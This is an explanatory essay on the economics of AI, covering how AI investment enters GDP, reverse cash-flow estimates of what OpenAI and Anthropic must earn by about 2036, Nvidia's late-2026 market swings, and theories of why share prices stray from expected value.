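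The US national accounts have no line for AI, so economists estimate its contribution from the categories most likely to contain it. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related investment made up about 39% of US growth in the first nine months of 2025. Such figures include imported equipment, and the categories also cover ordinary software and computers. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, argued in early 2026 that AI investment had added almost nothing to growth in 2025 once imports were subtracted. The two estimates differ mainly in how they treat imports, and neither is much of a guide to how useful the equipment was.

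GDP growth also depends on the change in spending. If companies spend $500 billion on data centres one year and $500 billion the next, the second year's spending adds nothing to growth, though it keeps GDP at its higher level. A construction boom can therefore lift growth for a few years and then stop doing so, even if spending stays high.

How AI developers' revenue enters GDP depends on who pays. A household's ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption. But when a law firm pays for Claude, the payment is usually an intermediate input, like its electricity bill, and GDP doesn't count it separately. If the firm sells more legal work, or does the same work with fewer purchases from others, the gain appears in the firm's own contribution to GDP. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic received 55% of business spending on language model APIs, so most of its effect on GDP probably depends on what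 its customers do with its models.

GDP also counts a data centre in the period when builders put it up, whether or not anyone later uses it. And because GDP is a gross measure, it doesn't subtract the value that chips lose as they age. If a chip is obsolete after five years, the economy has to replace it just to keep the same capacity.

Output per hour is a better place to look for the benefits, since it should rise if AI helps people get more done. The 2.1% rise doesn't clearly show an AI effect or rule one out. If AI had added half a percentage point, everything else would have contributed 1.6 points, which wouldn't be unusual. One year's growth is too noisy to tell whether AI had that effect or none, and output per hour also rises when workers have more equipment.

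### Benefits that the figures miss

The strongest reason to think these figures understate what AI has already done is that people get a lot from it without paying much. GDP leaves out consumer surplus, the difference between what a service is worth to its users and what they pay for it. If someone uses a free chatbot to understand a medical letter and would have paid $20 for the explanation, GDP may not change.

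The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated this benefit in a 2025 article in the *Wall Street Journal*. They asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which comes to roughly $97 billion a year across about 82 million adult users. That is close to OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, though it covers only the United States in 2024. If use has grown a lot since then, the unmeasured benefit could now be several times the two companies' revenue.

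The $97 billion estimate may be too high, because people tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and a few heavy users can pull up an average. Some of it is probably also counted in GDP already, since people who use chatbots at work may produce more there. Even at face value, it was only about a third of one percent of US output in 2024, and it would have to be about ten times larger to matter at the scale of the whole economy.

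Consumer surplus also does not benefit shareholders unless the companies can later charge for more of it, which is difficult while several of them sell similar models.

The benefits of AI may also be less visible because firms are still learning to use it. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this pattern as a productivity J-curve. When a company adopts a new technology, its staff spend time redesigning their work, training and organising data. This time is an investment, but accountants mostly record it as a cost. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high later, when they benefit.

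Hidden investment is a plausible explanation for weak productivity figures in the case of AI, but it could be used to explain away any disappointing figure. Testing it requires waiting. If companies were making large hidden investments in 2026, growth in output per hour should rise well above 2.1% once they finish investing, even if their spending on new data centres slows.

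## What would AI companies have to earn to justify their prices?

Whether investors were paying too much for AI companies in late 2026 depends mostly on profits in the 2030s, which nobody knows yet. A reverse cash-flow calculation starts with a company's price and solves for the future revenue or profit that would justify it. For the loss-making firm in the first section, the $54.5 billion price, the early losses and the 10% discount rate are enough to calculate the later profit of $10 billion a year.

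Investors often take a shortcut instead, dividing a company's price by its sales and comparing the result with other companies'. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch*, made this comparison in August 2026, when several backers expected Anthropic to go public at $2 trillion. That was about 43 times its last disclosed revenue run rate of $47 billion, while investors were paying about 55 times revenue for companies they saw as AI winners, such as Palantir. Dina concluded that $2 trillion would not be an outlier. But the comparison shows only that Anthropic would be cheaper relative to revenue than companies like Palantir, which may themselves be overpriced. A reverse cash-flow calculation doesn't depend on other companies' prices, though it needs assumptions about the distant future.

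### Running the formula backwards

Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, did the calculation for OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion, the prices in their spring 2026 funding rounds. He assumed that each company's revenue grows at a steady percentage rate for ten years and then at 2% a year for ever. He solved for the revenue in year ten, roughly 2036, that makes the discounted cash flows add up to the price:

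λP = Σ Rₜmₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ + q × R₁₀m₁₀(1 + g)/[(r − g)(1 + r)¹⁰]

The sum Σ runs over years 1 to 10, and the symbols mean the following:

- P is the price, and λ is the fraction of it that the business itself has to justify. If a tenth of the price pays for cash in the bank, λ is 0.9.
- Rₜ is revenue in year t. It grows from the current run rate, R₀, to R₁₀, the number Peterson solved for.
- mₜ is the cash margin, the fraction of revenue left after running costs, taxes and investment, including the cost of training new models. It rises in equal steps from m₀ today to the mature margin, m₁₀.
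- r is the discount rate, and g is the growth rate after year ten.
- q scales the terminal value, the part of the valuation that comes from cash flows after year ten. Setting q to 1 counts all of it.

The terminal value has this form because a cash flow that grows at g forever is worth next year's amount divided by (r − g).

For OpenAI, Peterson started from a run rate of $24 billion and a cash margin of −10%. With a 15% discount rate, a 25% mature margin, and λ and q both equal to 1, the answer is $1.32 trillion. Revenue would have to grow by 49% a year for ten years. Putting these numbers back into the formula gives the following path:

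| Year | Revenue | Cash margin | Cash flow | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36bn | −6.5% | −$2.3bn | −$2.0bn |
| 3 | $80bn | 0.5% | $0.4bn | $0.3bn |
| 5 | $178bn | 7.5% | $13bn | $7bn |
| 8 | $593bn | 18% | $107bn | $35bn |
| 10 | $1,321bn | 25% | $330bn | $82bn |
| Years 1–10 together | | | | $211bn |
| After year 10 | | | | $641bn |

The last row comes from a cash flow of $337 billion in year eleven. Dividing that by 0.13 gives a value of $2.59 trillion at the end of year ten, and discounting this value over ten years at 15% gives $641 billion. The two totals add up to the $852 billion price.

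Under the same assumptions, Anthropic would need $1.47 trillion in annual revenue, which means growing 41% a year from a $47 billion run rate. The revenue required of each company is more than three and a half times what Nvidia sold in the four quarters to October 2026. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% mature margin, the requirements fall to $347 billion for OpenAI and $386 billion for Anthropic, and the growth rates fall to 31% and 23%. OpenAI's requirement would then be slightly below Nvidia's current annual sales.

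### The assumptions that matter most

Cash flows after year ten account for 75% of OpenAI's price and 74% of Anthropic's. With the lower discount rate and higher margin, OpenAI's share rises to 80%. The first seven years contribute only $41 billion of OpenAI's $852 billion price.

This is why current sales barely affect the answer. Peterson found that doubling both companies' starting revenue lowers the required year-ten revenue by only 2–3%. Other changes matter far more:

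| Assumptions | OpenAI, year-ten revenue | Anthropic, year-ten revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 15% discount rate, 25% mature margin | $1.32tn | $1.47tn |
| Mature margin of 40% | $0.80tn | $0.88tn |
| Discount rate of 10% | $0.57tn | $0.64tn |
| Discount rate of 10% and mature margin of 40% | $0.35tn | $0.39tn |
| Negative cash flow for the first five years | $1.44tn | $1.63tn |
| Business has to justify only 75% of the price | $0.98tn | $1.09tn |
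| Only half the terminal value counts | $2.17tn | $2.39tn |

The discount rate has a large effect because it affects the terminal value twice, through (r − g) and through the ten years of discounting. Each dollar of cash flow in year ten implies later cash flows worth $1.94 today at 15%, and $4.92 at 10%. Neither rate is unreasonable. Ten-year US government bonds paid 5.02% on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), so investors would get about five percentage points for bearing risk at 10% and about ten at 15%.

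There is more evidence about margins, and it makes 40% look optimistic. Peterson calculated that ServiceNow, which sells software subscriptions, turned 34.5% of its 2025 revenue into cash after capital spending, and that Accenture, a consulting firm, turned 15.6%. Subtracting the value of shares given to staff lowers these figures to 19.7% and 12.6%. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. It later reported a gross margin above 80%, but that figure excluded the cost of training models and the fees it pays to distributors.

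Peterson's path may also be too optimistic in its early years. On that path, OpenAI generates a net $14.6 billion over the first five years. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* described an OpenAI projection in which the company would use up $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. Substituting losses on that scale raises the required revenue from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion. But the same projection had revenue reaching $350 billion in 2030, well ahead of Peterson's path.

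A single path also leaves out the chance of failure. Suppose investors think OpenAI has a one-in-five chance of success and will otherwise be worth nothing. To justify its price, the company would have to be worth $4.26 trillion if it succeeds. Even with a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, that requires year-ten revenue of about $1.8 trillion instead of $347 billion. Investors who demand 15% may already be partly allowing for failure, so combining that rate with the one-in-five chance could count the same risk twice.

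Kurz, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model*, argue that this is a general weakness of the method. The usual formula combines the odds of passing each milestone into one growth rate and one discount rate, so two analysts who disagree can't tell which milestone they disagree about. It also leaves out the value of managers' freedom to expand a project that goes well or abandon one that doesn't. They propose valuing the milestones separately, but have tried this on only one company, an energy software firm. For AI developers, the freedom to abandon a project may not be worth much. Peterson cites a Reuters report on a confidential version of Anthropic's prospectus, in which about 80% of at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations couldn't be cancelled or were payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity.

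### The higher prices of late 2026

By October, OpenAI's backers were discussing a price of $1.43 trillion, including the new investment, and Anthropic's were discussing $2 trillion. Peterson repeated the calculation at those prices. At the 15% rate and 25% margin, the two companies' combined revenue in year ten would have to reach $5.37 trillion, up from $2.79 trillion at the spring prices. At the 10% rate and 40% margin, it would have to reach $1.41 trillion, up from $733 billion.

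Interpolating between Peterson's results suggests that OpenAI would have to earn about $1.96 trillion on the harsher assumptions, or $520 billion on the easier ones, to justify its reduced asking price of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic would have to earn about $2.3 trillion or $610 billion to justify its IPO price of $1.5 trillion, which includes promised shares. Its sale of new shares brought in $119.5 billion, about 8% of that valuation, so its business would have to earn slightly less than these figures.

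Anthropic's price has moved a lot since then. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at its first-day close, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). EconoTimes reported that the shares then fell to roughly $82 before rising above $110 a week later, on 1 December, which put the company back at about $2 trillion. On the harsher assumptions, the year-ten revenue needed to justify the price rose from about $2.3 trillion to $3.1 trillion in that week. It seems unlikely that investors learned enough about 2036 in seven days to explain that change. Anthropic was joining a large-company share index at about that time, and funds that track an index have to buy its members regardless of price.

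Both companies were ahead of the growth their spring prices required. Although OpenAI's run rate had stalled, it was about $50 billion at the end of November, already above the $36 billion that Peterson's path has for its first full year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate, against $66 billion on its path. But these paths require growth above 40% a year for a decade, and one good year is weak evidence about growth in the ninth or tenth.

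### Who would pay that much?

Subscriptions alone wouldn't bring in enough revenue. In February 2026, OpenAI had more than 50 million paying consumers and 9 million paying business users. Peterson considers a future with 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats, which would bring in only $53 billion a year at roughly current subscription prices. To justify the spring valuation, customers who pay according to how much they use the models would have to provide another $295 billion on the easier assumptions, or $1.27 trillion on the harsher ones.

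That usage could grow enormously as companies give models more work, but revenue won't necessarily grow with it. Peterson calculated that customers on a platform run by the cloud company Vercel nearly doubled their use of OpenAI's models between June and July 2026, while the value of that use at list prices rose only about 15%. Vercel's customers may not be typical, and the comparison covers only one month. Still, cheaper models and more efficient tools let customers do more for the same money.

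Peterson also compared the required revenue with possible worldwide spending on AI software and services in 2036. To justify their spring prices, OpenAI and Anthropic would need 56% of a $5 trillion total on the harsher assumptions and 15% on the easier ones. They would need 140% of a $2 trillion total on the harsher assumptions, which is impossible. Gartner, a research firm, forecast $1.04 trillion of such spending in 2026, though its categories are different and it may count sales between businesses more than once.

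The companies may find other income. OpenAI has begun selling advertising and has taken a stake in Thrive Holdings, which owns accounting and IT businesses. Its finance chief has also proposed licensing deals for scientific discoveries. Peterson doubts that ordinary services would fill the gap, since a business with Accenture's cash flow would supply only about 3% of what either company needs in year ten under the harsher assumptions. A share in several very successful drugs could supply more, but nobody outside the companies can yet estimate how much.

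### A simpler calculation for Nvidia

Nvidia is already very profitable, so its price requires less guessing. According to Xinhua, its shares fell 7.81% on 4 December, leaving the company worth about $3.35 trillion. At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia earns $261 billion a year, so investors were paying about 13 times that.

If all of that profit were cash for shareholders and grew at rate g for ever, the company would be worth:

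P = E(1 + g)/(r − g)

Here E is the current annual profit and r is the discount rate. At a 10% discount rate, 2% annual growth gives a value of $261 billion × 1.02/0.08, or $3.33 trillion. Nvidia therefore only had to raise its current profit at roughly the pace of inflation to justify its December price.

Nvidia's record price in October required much more profit. At nearly $6 trillion, the company cost 25 times its annualized profit from the latest published quarter, a multiple near its lowest in years, according to Deccan Chronicle. With the same 10% discount rate and 2% growth after year ten, profit would have had to grow about 11% a year for ten years, to roughly $700 billion. By December, the profit required in year ten was about $320 billion.

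Investors may not have changed their forecasts that much, because some may have started to demand a higher return. At a 15% discount rate, the December price requires profit to grow by about 10% a year for ten years.

A forecast of flat profit was also less pessimistic than it sounds. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in its next quarter, up from $115.8 billion, but secwatch.observer notes that the quarter has an extra week and that the company expects a lower gross margin of 71–72%. Nvidia also expects $11 billion of operating expenses, so its operating profit per week would be about 2% lower than in the last quarter. The share price was also well above what Nvidia would be worth in a slump. If profit stayed at $261 billion for three years, then halved and grew at 2% a year, the company would be worth about $1.9 trillion at a 10% discount rate.

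Nvidia's profit is now 56% of its revenue. If competitors pushed that down to 30%, as Christiano expected them to start doing in 2021, Nvidia would have to sell $870 billion a year, nearly twice as much as now, to earn the same profit. The calculation also counts all profit as money for shareholders, but Nvidia paid out $28.1 billion in dividends and share buybacks in the latest quarter, 43% of its net income. The rest is worth as much to shareholders as a payout only if Nvidia invests it well.

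### How two calculations from 2024 fared

In June 2024, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, estimated in *AI's $600B Question* that companies using AI computers would need $600 billion of revenue to pay for one year's equipment. He expected Nvidia's data-centre sales to reach $150 billion a year by the end of 2024. He doubled this to cover buildings, energy and other costs, and doubled it again so that the companies using the computers could earn a 50% gross margin. OpenAI had the most AI revenue at the time, about $3.4 billion a year.

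For late 2026, Cahn's method starts from $430 billion a year of data-centre sales and gives a required revenue of $1.72 trillion, almost three times the earlier figure. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue in the third quarter was equivalent to about $108 billion a year, about 32 times OpenAI's revenue in 2024. The gap that worried Cahn, between required and actual revenue, had widened by about $1 trillion, but required revenue had fallen from 176 times actual revenue to 16 times. Both comparisons leave out the AI revenue of large companies such as Google and Microsoft.

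A month before Cahn's essay, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Nvidia's share price to work out what investors expected of the whole industry. Nvidia was worth a little over $2 trillion, which Todd thought implied AI chip sales of about $200 billion a year by 2027. He added 80% for other hardware and electricity and a further 40% for the software companies' own costs, so AI software would have to earn about $500 billion a year. Users would have to get more out of the software than they paid for it, so he titled the essay *The market expects AI software to create trillions of dollars of value by 2027*.

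Todd's figure for chips was too low. By autumn 2026 Nvidia alone was selling more than twice as much, so anyone who took the price as a forecast in 2024 would have underestimated the equipment boom. People picked out Nvidia because it did so well, so this isn't evidence that prices are usually too cautious.

It's harder to say whether software revenue kept up, because the answer depends on how much ordinary software with AI features one counts. With $430 billion of chips, Todd's method would require about $1.08 trillion of software revenue. Gartner's forecast for 2026 is close to that, while OpenAI and Anthropic were selling about a tenth as much. Both essays estimated software revenue from spending on chips, which is a weak step because companies can keep buying chips for years in the hope of revenue that hasn't arrived.

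### From company profit to total benefit

If OpenAI and Anthropic earn what their spring prices require, they would have about $697 billion of cash flow in year ten on the harsher assumptions and about $293 billion on the easier ones. How much the world would benefit depends on what share of the total value they capture.

The best-known estimate of that share comes from William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). He estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the total social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. They kept about 7% of the gains at first, and competitors and imitators then reduced that share by about 20% a year. For example, if an invention saved the economy $100 every year forever, its maker would earn $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. At a 9% discount rate, the savings would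 be worth $1,111 today and the maker's profits $24, or 2.2% of the savings.

The same cash flow implies very different total benefits at different shares:

| Share that the two companies keep | Yearly benefit if cash flow is $697bn | Yearly benefit if cash flow is $293bn |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.4tn | $0.6tn |
| 20% | $3.5tn | $1.5tn |
| 10% | $7.0tn | $2.9tn |
| 2.2% | $32tn | $13tn |

In the bottom row, two companies' products would bring benefits worth between two fifths and all of US GDP in 2025. Benefits that large would transform the economy, but we can't infer from the prices that investors expected this, because 2.2% is probably the wrong share to use. Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on capital, while a share price also includes the normal return, and AI developers need a lot of capital. His figure is also an average over half a century of innovations, many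 of which other firms could copy quickly. Investors who value Anthropic at $2 trillion presumably expect it to do better than the average innovator.

In his 1986 paper *Profiting from Technological Innovation*, David Teece argued that inventors tend to lose the profits when rivals can easily copy the invention and other firms own what it takes to sell it, such as factories, distribution networks or service staff. For example, the British company EMI brought the CT scanner to market, but competitors such as General Electric, which already had the sales and service networks that hospitals relied on, soon overtook it.

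AI developers depend on other firms in a similar way. Peterson reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud companies' online marketplaces, which kept about 16% of those sales as fees. The same cloud companies rent computers to Anthropic and may sell competing models. Customers can also keep the gains from AI. The biotechnology firm Ginkgo used experiments that OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed to cut the cost of producing one protein by 40%, then sold a product based on the work, but neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share. The robot maker Figure stopped using OpenAI's models and built its own.

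AI companies may also keep a larger share of the value they create than innovators usually do. Few companies can afford to train the best models, and customers who have rebuilt their work around one model may be slow to switch. Nvidia keeps about three quarters of its revenue as gross profit, which shows that a company in this industry can hold on to a large share for years. If Teece is right, a company's price depends on who controls the chips, data centres and customers as well as on how useful AI turns out to be. An AI developer's shares could therefore fall because AI had become cheap and plentiful, even though that would benefit the people who use it.

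### When the profit is somebody else's loss

Dividing profit by a capture share assumes that the profit is part of a larger gain. Some of it may instead be income taken from others, as when a chatbot wins advertising revenue from a search engine. Replacing workers is more complicated because the effect on output depends on what those workers do next.

Suppose a company pays its call-centre staff $100 million a year and replaces them with an AI service that does the job equally well for $40 million. The company saves $60 million, and the AI developer makes $30 million after spending $10 million on electricity and equipment to run the service. If the former staff find new jobs producing $100 million of other goods and services, the economy gains $90 million a year. If they can only find work worth $70 million, it gains $60 million. If none of them finds work, the economy loses $10 million a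 year, because callers get the same service as before and running it uses up $10 million of resources.

The AI developer makes $30 million in all three cases, and its shares would be worth the same in each. Its profit is a third of the economy's gain in the first case and half of it in the second. In the third, the economy gains nothing, and the developer's profit and the customer's savings both come from the staff's lost wages.

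If hundreds of millions of subscriptions would bring in only $53 billion a year, much of the rest of the revenue that Peterson calculated would probably have to come from budgets that now pay for people's work. In the past, people who lost one kind of job have usually found others, so the third case is extreme for the economy as a whole. But finding new work can take years, and in the meantime the developer's profit can rise much faster than output.

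## How far can a price stray from what investors expect on average?

A reverse cash-flow calculation assumes that a price is investors' average forecast, discounted at a fixed rate. Nvidia's price in November 2026 didn't fit that assumption. The company lost about $1 trillion in market value in the six trading days after its chief executive resigned, then regained nearly all of it in one day when he returned. The only results it published in between beat analysts' expectations.

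### Nvidia loses and regains $1 trillion

A price can stray far above what investors expect on average when they disagree and pessimists can't easily sell short. "Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion" (Miller, 1977) argues that the price then mostly reflects the views of optimists. "Can the Market Add and Subtract?" (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) documents an extreme case. In March 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of its subsidiary Palm to the public and planned to give its own shareholders the rest, about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06 and 3Com at $81.81, which implied that the rest of 3Com was worth about −$63 per share. Few Palm shares were available to borrow, so short sellers could not quickly correct the price. Shares in private AI companies are also hard to short, so their valuations may exceed the average investor's estimate of their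 value.

| Date (2026) | Nvidia's market capitalization | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | Nearly $6tn | Record high |
| 30 October | $4.93tn | |
| 11 November | $4.19tn | Last close before the resignation |
| 12 November | $4.01tn | Huang resigns |
| 20 November | $3.03tn | AI shares fall sharply |
| 23 November | $3.98tn | Huang returns |
| 4 December | $3.35tn | Report of a delayed filing |

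The 12 November figure uses the closing price of $166.19 in AiSeek's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026). The 23 November figure and that day's gain of $952 billion come from 中新经纬's *英伟达市值，单日大增逾9500亿美元，创全球纪录* (2026). The other mid-November values are calculated from the reported daily changes and a count of about 24.1 billion shares.

Nvidia lost much less value when Huang resigned than it gained on his return. This counts against the simplest reading, suggested by the title of Hong's *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (2026), that investors thought Huang was worth the difference. The shares fell more than 14% in early trading on 12 November but closed only 4.3% down, a loss of about $180 billion. Investors had already marked the company down as the scandal grew. AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) put that week's loss at about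 $800 billion while the shares were near their low for the day. By the close it was nearer $440 billion, still less than half of the gain on his return.

More than half of the fall between 12 and 20 November came on the last day, when Nvidia dropped 14%. Advanced Micro Devices, a rival chip designer, dropped 13.3% the same day, and the memory maker Micron 13.9%, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). If investors had mainly feared that Nvidia would struggle without Huang, its rival should have gained. Investors also had other worries that day, including a possible slowdown in data-centre construction, tighter limits on chip exports, and election victories for candidates who wanted fewer data centres. AI shares had also plunged on 5 November, a week before the resignation, as Scripps News' *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*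 (2026) reported.

Nvidia's results of 17 November are also hard to interpret, because good and bad news arrived within about an hour of each other. Revenue had doubled in a year, but Nvidia forecast a lower gross margin, and its chairman told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. The next day the shares rose 2.7% and then closed 2.9% lower, according to *S&P 500 losing streak hits five days* (Choe, 2026).

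The jump on 23 November could overstate or understate Huang's value to shareholders. The Nasdaq Composite index rose 6.5% that day. If Nvidia would have risen that much without his return, he accounted for only about $755 billion of its gain, although his return probably caused much of the index's rise too. But some investors must have thought beforehand that he might return. If they put the chance at one in five, the price already included a fifth of the benefit, and the whole benefit was about $1.2 trillion. By 4 December Nvidia had lost two thirds of the gain with Huang still in charge, so the $3.03 trillion valuation didn't reflect only his absence.

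A clearer case of news about profits came in August, when Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its next fiscal year, compared with the 45% analysts had expected. Its shares rose 8.7%, adding $442 billion in market value, according to 智通财经's *英伟达(NVDA.US)暴涨超8.7%市值增加约4420亿美元 创个股史上第二大单日涨幅* (2026). The forecast implied about 17% more revenue than analysts had expected, and the share price rose by about half that percentage.

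Huang's return did not change what AI models could do, and it probably did not change how much computing power the world would buy. It could have changed how much of that business investors expected Nvidia to win, and how risky they thought the company was. So Nvidia, the largest supplier to the AI industry, can gain almost $1 trillion in a day without investors becoming more optimistic about AI. The fall on 20 November is better evidence of how investors viewed AI, because it hit competing chip companies about equally while shares in makers of household staples rose.

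### News about profits and news about required returns

Economists have a standard way to divide up such movements. John Campbell and Robert Shiller developed it in *The Dividend-Price Ratio and Expectations of Future Dividends and Discount Factors* (1988), and Campbell later turned it into a formula for unexpected returns:

u ≈ (ΔG₀ + ρΔG₁ + ρ²ΔG₂ + …) − (ρΔR₁ + ρ²ΔR₂ + …)

Here u is the part of a share's return that investors didn't expect. ΔGₜ is the change in their forecast of how fast payments to shareholders will grow t years from now, and ΔRₜ is the change in the return they require in that year. The number ρ is slightly below 1 and gives distant years less weight. It is about 0.96 a year for the US market and lower for companies that pay out more relative to their price. The formula uses logarithms of growth and returns so that they can be added.

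The first bracket is news about cash flows, and the second is news about discount rates. The second has a minus sign because investors who require a higher return will pay less today for the same future payments. The formula follows almost entirely from the definition of a return. Its main assumption is that prices can't outgrow payments to shareholders forever.

Nvidia's share price rose about 27% in logarithms on 23 November. If all its profit counts as a payment to shareholders, as in the previous section, ρ is roughly 0.93. In that case, investors could have produced the same rise either by expecting profit to grow 6.3 percentage points a year faster for five years, or by keeping the same forecast and accepting a return about two points lower in every future year.

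To separate the two, economists use past data to estimate how well prices and other measures predict later returns. They use those predictions to estimate how much of a price movement came from discount rates, and attribute the rest to cash flows. Tuomo Vuolteenaho did this for individual US companies in *What Drives Firm-Level Stock Returns?* (2002) and found that news about cash flows mattered most. News about discount rates tended to affect many companies at once, so it mattered more for the market as a whole. On that evidence, Nvidia's jump mostly reflected a change in expected profits. Uncertainty about one company's leadership shouldn't raise its required return much, because investors can spread their money across many companies. But diversifying this way is harder when the company is one of the largest holdings in almost every index fund.

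The sell-off of 20 November affected much of the market, so discount rates are a more likely cause. Interest rates didn't cause it, because the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 5.04% to 4.93%, which by itself would have raised Nvidia's price by about 1.5%. Either investors expected lower profits or the risk premium had risen. The risk premium is the extra return investors demand for holding an asset that may do badly when they can least afford it. Richard Saperstein, an investment manager quoted by Inquisitr, blamed slower data-centre construction, less funding for AI projects and slower earnings growth, all of which concern cash flows. Nobody can check such explanations using the price alone.

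### Do prices move too much?

In *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* (1981), Shiller argued that changes in expected dividends couldn't explain most of the movement in share prices. He started from a property of good forecasts. The actual outcome equals the forecast plus a surprise, and if the forecaster has used the available information well, the surprise is unrelated to the forecast. Then:

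Var(outcome) = Var(forecast) + Var(surprise)

Var is the variance, a measure of how spread out a number's possible values are. Outcomes should therefore vary more than forecasts. The firm in the first section with a one-in-five chance of success is an extreme example, worth $54.5 billion today and either $500 billion or nothing in five years.

For each year back to 1871, Shiller calculated what US share prices would have been if investors had known all later dividends, using a constant discount rate. Actual prices should have been steadier than this series, but they were five to thirteen times too volatile for news about dividends to explain.

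The main reply is that discount rates aren't constant. People who have lost income or fear for their jobs demand a higher return for holding shares, so prices can fall sharply in a recession even if long-run dividends hardly change. Shiller had already considered this and calculated that required returns would have to swing very widely to explain the price movements. Other critics argued that his test was statistically unreliable, partly because managers deliberately smooth dividends. Later work partly supported both sides. When US share prices have been high relative to dividends, returns over the following years have tended to be low, while dividends haven't grown much faster than usual.

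Investors might have knowingly accepted low returns in those years, or been too optimistic and later disappointed. Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with efficient markets, has long stressed that any test of whether prices are right also tests an assumption about the returns investors require. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) applies his point to AI, arguing that when a share looks too expensive, investors may have made a mistake, or the analyst may have misjudged the company's risk or its opportunities to grow.

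Either way, the consequence is similar for someone who wants to read AI forecasts from prices. In the previous section, Nvidia's profit in year ten had to reach about $700 billion to justify its October price but only $320 billion to justify its December price. If shares move as Shiller found, investors' profit forecasts probably changed by less than that difference.

In his 1986 article *Noise*, the economist Fischer Black proposed a rough limit, calling a market efficient if prices are between half and twice the true value. He guessed that nearly all markets meet this standard at least 90% of the time. From October to December, Nvidia's value ranged from nearly $6 trillion down to $3.03 trillion, which is within a factor of two. Its price could therefore have met Black's standard throughout, even though the required profit more than halved.

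### Shares as insurance against AI

Investors may also pay more for a share than its average payoff if it pays most when they most need money. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, applied this idea to AI in *Hedging the AI Singularity* (2025). If a sudden leap in AI would cost most people much of their income while enriching AI companies, people might buy shares in those companies as insurance and accept a low average return, as they do when they insure a house.

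Suppose a worker earns $100,000 a year and thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will halve that income. An AI share will pay $300 in that case and $100 otherwise, so it pays $120 on average. If an extra dollar is worth twice as much to the worker after the pay cut, the share is as attractive as a guaranteed payment of $136. Someone who inferred the worker's estimate from the payoffs and the $136, ignoring the share's value as insurance against the pay cut, would put it at 18%. If an extra dollar is worth eight times as much, which is within the range economists commonly assume, the share is as attractive as a guaranteed $194, and the inferred chance is 47%.

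The argument depends on who sets the price. The richest tenth of US households own nearly nine tenths of the shares that households hold, and much of their income comes from investments. If an AI boom doubled such a person's wealth, an extra dollar would be worth less to them in the boom. If it were worth half as much, and the payoffs were the same, they would value the share the same as a guaranteed $111, and the apparent chance of a boom would be 5%. So a belief that a boom has a 10% chance could look like 5% or 47% in the price, depending on how AI would affect the people who buy the shares.

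The insurance might also not pay out. A government might tax away the profits of companies that had put millions of people out of work, or the profits might go to a different company. AI could be bad for everyone, including shareholders in AI companies.

The behavior of AI shares in November is weak evidence against Chen's argument. On 20 November, US technology shares fell 7.3% while shares in makers of consumer staples rose 0.7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks are sharply lower* (2026). AI shares added to most investors' losses, as ordinary risky assets do. That doesn't rule out a large payoff in a disaster that hasn't happened yet. But an investor who already owns an index fund has a lot of money in AI companies and little reason to pay extra for more. Paying extra for protection against such a disaster probably makes sense for some workers with savings, but they own too few shares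 to explain trillions of dollars in AI company valuations.

### When pessimists can't bet against a company

The differences between price and average forecast described so far come from risk, but disagreement among investors can also raise a price. Someone who thinks a share is too expensive can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. If short selling is impossible, a pessimist can only avoid the share, and the price reflects the views of the optimists who buy it.

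J. Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (1978) that the price can then exceed what even the most optimistic investor thinks the share is worth. Suppose a share will pay $100 in two years if an AI product succeeds, and nothing otherwise. In a year the company will demonstrate the product, and everyone agrees the demonstration is equally likely to go well or badly. Ann would put the chance of success at 80% after a good demonstration and 20% after a bad one. Ben trusts the demonstration less and would say 60% and 40%.

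Ann and Ben both now think the product has a 50% chance, so if they had to keep the share for two years, neither would pay more than $50. But if the demonstration goes well, Ann will pay $80 for the share, and if it goes badly, Ben will pay $40. Whoever owns the share today can then keep it or sell it to the other, so it is worth $60 now, the average of $80 and $40. The extra $10 comes entirely from the chance to sell to someone more optimistic. If Ann and Ben could sell short without limit, competition between them would bring the price down to $50.

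Nvidia is fairly easy to sell short because there are billions of shares to borrow, but doing so is risky. Someone who shorted it at the close on 20 November had lost 31% of the position's value by the next close, even if they were right that it was overpriced. Many sceptics will therefore bet only small amounts, so prices can stay too high even when many people think they are.

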